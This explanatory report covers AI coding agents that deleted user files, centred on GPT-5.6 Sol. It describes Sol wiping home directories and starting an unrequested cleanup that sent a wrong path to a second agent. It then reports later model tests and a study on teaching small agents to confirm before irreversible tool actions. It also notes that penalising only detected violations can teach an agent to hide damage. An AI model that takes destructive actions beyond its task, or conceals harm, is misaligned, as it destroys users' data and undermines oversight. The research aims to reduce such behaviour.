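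After the release in July 2026, users reported that Sol had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, in most cases the user had given the agent full access, without a sandbox (a barrier around what it can change) or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the agent tried to change the setting for the home directory's location to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare but said they should not happen even with full access.

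In another report, covered in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said that Sol completed its task correctly and then began a cleanup that nobody had requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete file path to a second agent, which started deleting files from Kudish's home directory, though he had backups.

By default, Codex's sandbox confines edits to the project folder, which limits damage to the rest of the computer even if the model has learned nothing about home directories. Users can switch the sandbox off, and any remaining protection then depends on the model. 0dev's *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models* lists three later changes: instructions not to reuse system settings in this way, stronger automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and more reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.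 These measures address a failure that users had already found. If a penalty applies only to detected violations, undetected ones go unpenalised, and an agent may learn to hide damage instead of avoiding it.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). It was also flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Half of Sol's rate could still be higher than GPT-5.5's, although the measurements are not directly comparable. *GPT-6 Astra the system card, alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing general conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on everyday tasks.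 The objection is sound, but a fall in destructive actions on those tasks is still an improvement.

Anthropic has also tested its models for destructive behaviour in coding. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises the results and gives rates of 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, and 18–25% for the later Mythos Preview. In these tests the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response, so the rates don't show how often either model destroys data in normal use.

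### Teaching small agents what their tools do

The Codex results do not show whether an agent can learn caution in general or only with the actions it practised. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested this in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* by training small language models with one set of tools and then giving them another.

In the training environment, the model acts as an office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, email, calendars and tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych classified each tool by whether it only reads or computes something, makes changes the agent can correct later, or does something nobody can undo. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The model's instructions require it to ask before any irreversible action, and a program replays its actions to check whether it asked.

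Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained it to imitate about 21,000 examples of good tool use, nearly 6,000 of them from the office world. After this training, it took no such actions, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

They also tested it in an online shop with 17 tools it had never used, where the irreversible actions were placing an order, cancelling one and requesting a refund. The table shows the results on 547 shop tasks for several kinds of training.

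| Training | Tasks solved | Irreversible actions without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Office and public examples | 79% | 37 |
| The same, with refusals filtered out of the public examples | 83% | 24 |
| Filtered examples, with each tool's effect in its description | 84% | 19 |
| Filtered examples, with some of declining unsuitable tools | 74% | 64 |
| Filtered examples, then suppression of labelled mistakes | 63% | 16 |
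| Filtered examples, then comparison of good and bad actions | 67% | 5 |

Training that eliminated unconfirmed actions in the office made them three to five times as common in the shop. When the task was to buy something, every model trained on examples alone paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. The researchers think the models had learned to ask in response to the names of the office tools. The untrained model had a more general habit of asking before it spent money, and training weakened that habit.

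Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed actions in the shop rising from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. Part of that increase may have come from the models doing more in the shop overall. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, had solved only 13% of the shop tasks before training, so it had fewer chances to spend money without asking. This explanation works less well for Qwen3-4B, which had already solved 74%.

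Kovalenko and Redchych tried to break the link with tool names by writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples. The number of unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance, but the share of purchases the model made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. They think the models need to see irreversible tools under many more names.

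The suppression method is the closest to a penalty. It lowers the probability of actions labelled as mistakes, such as deleting something without asking or using several calls where one would do. It reduced unconfirmed actions in the shop from 24 to 16, but its success rate was 21 points lower than that of a model given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. Some correct actions in the shop resembled mistakes from the office. The model had learned not to handle items one at a time, so it succeeded in only 30% of tasks that required adding several products to a basket, down from 96%.
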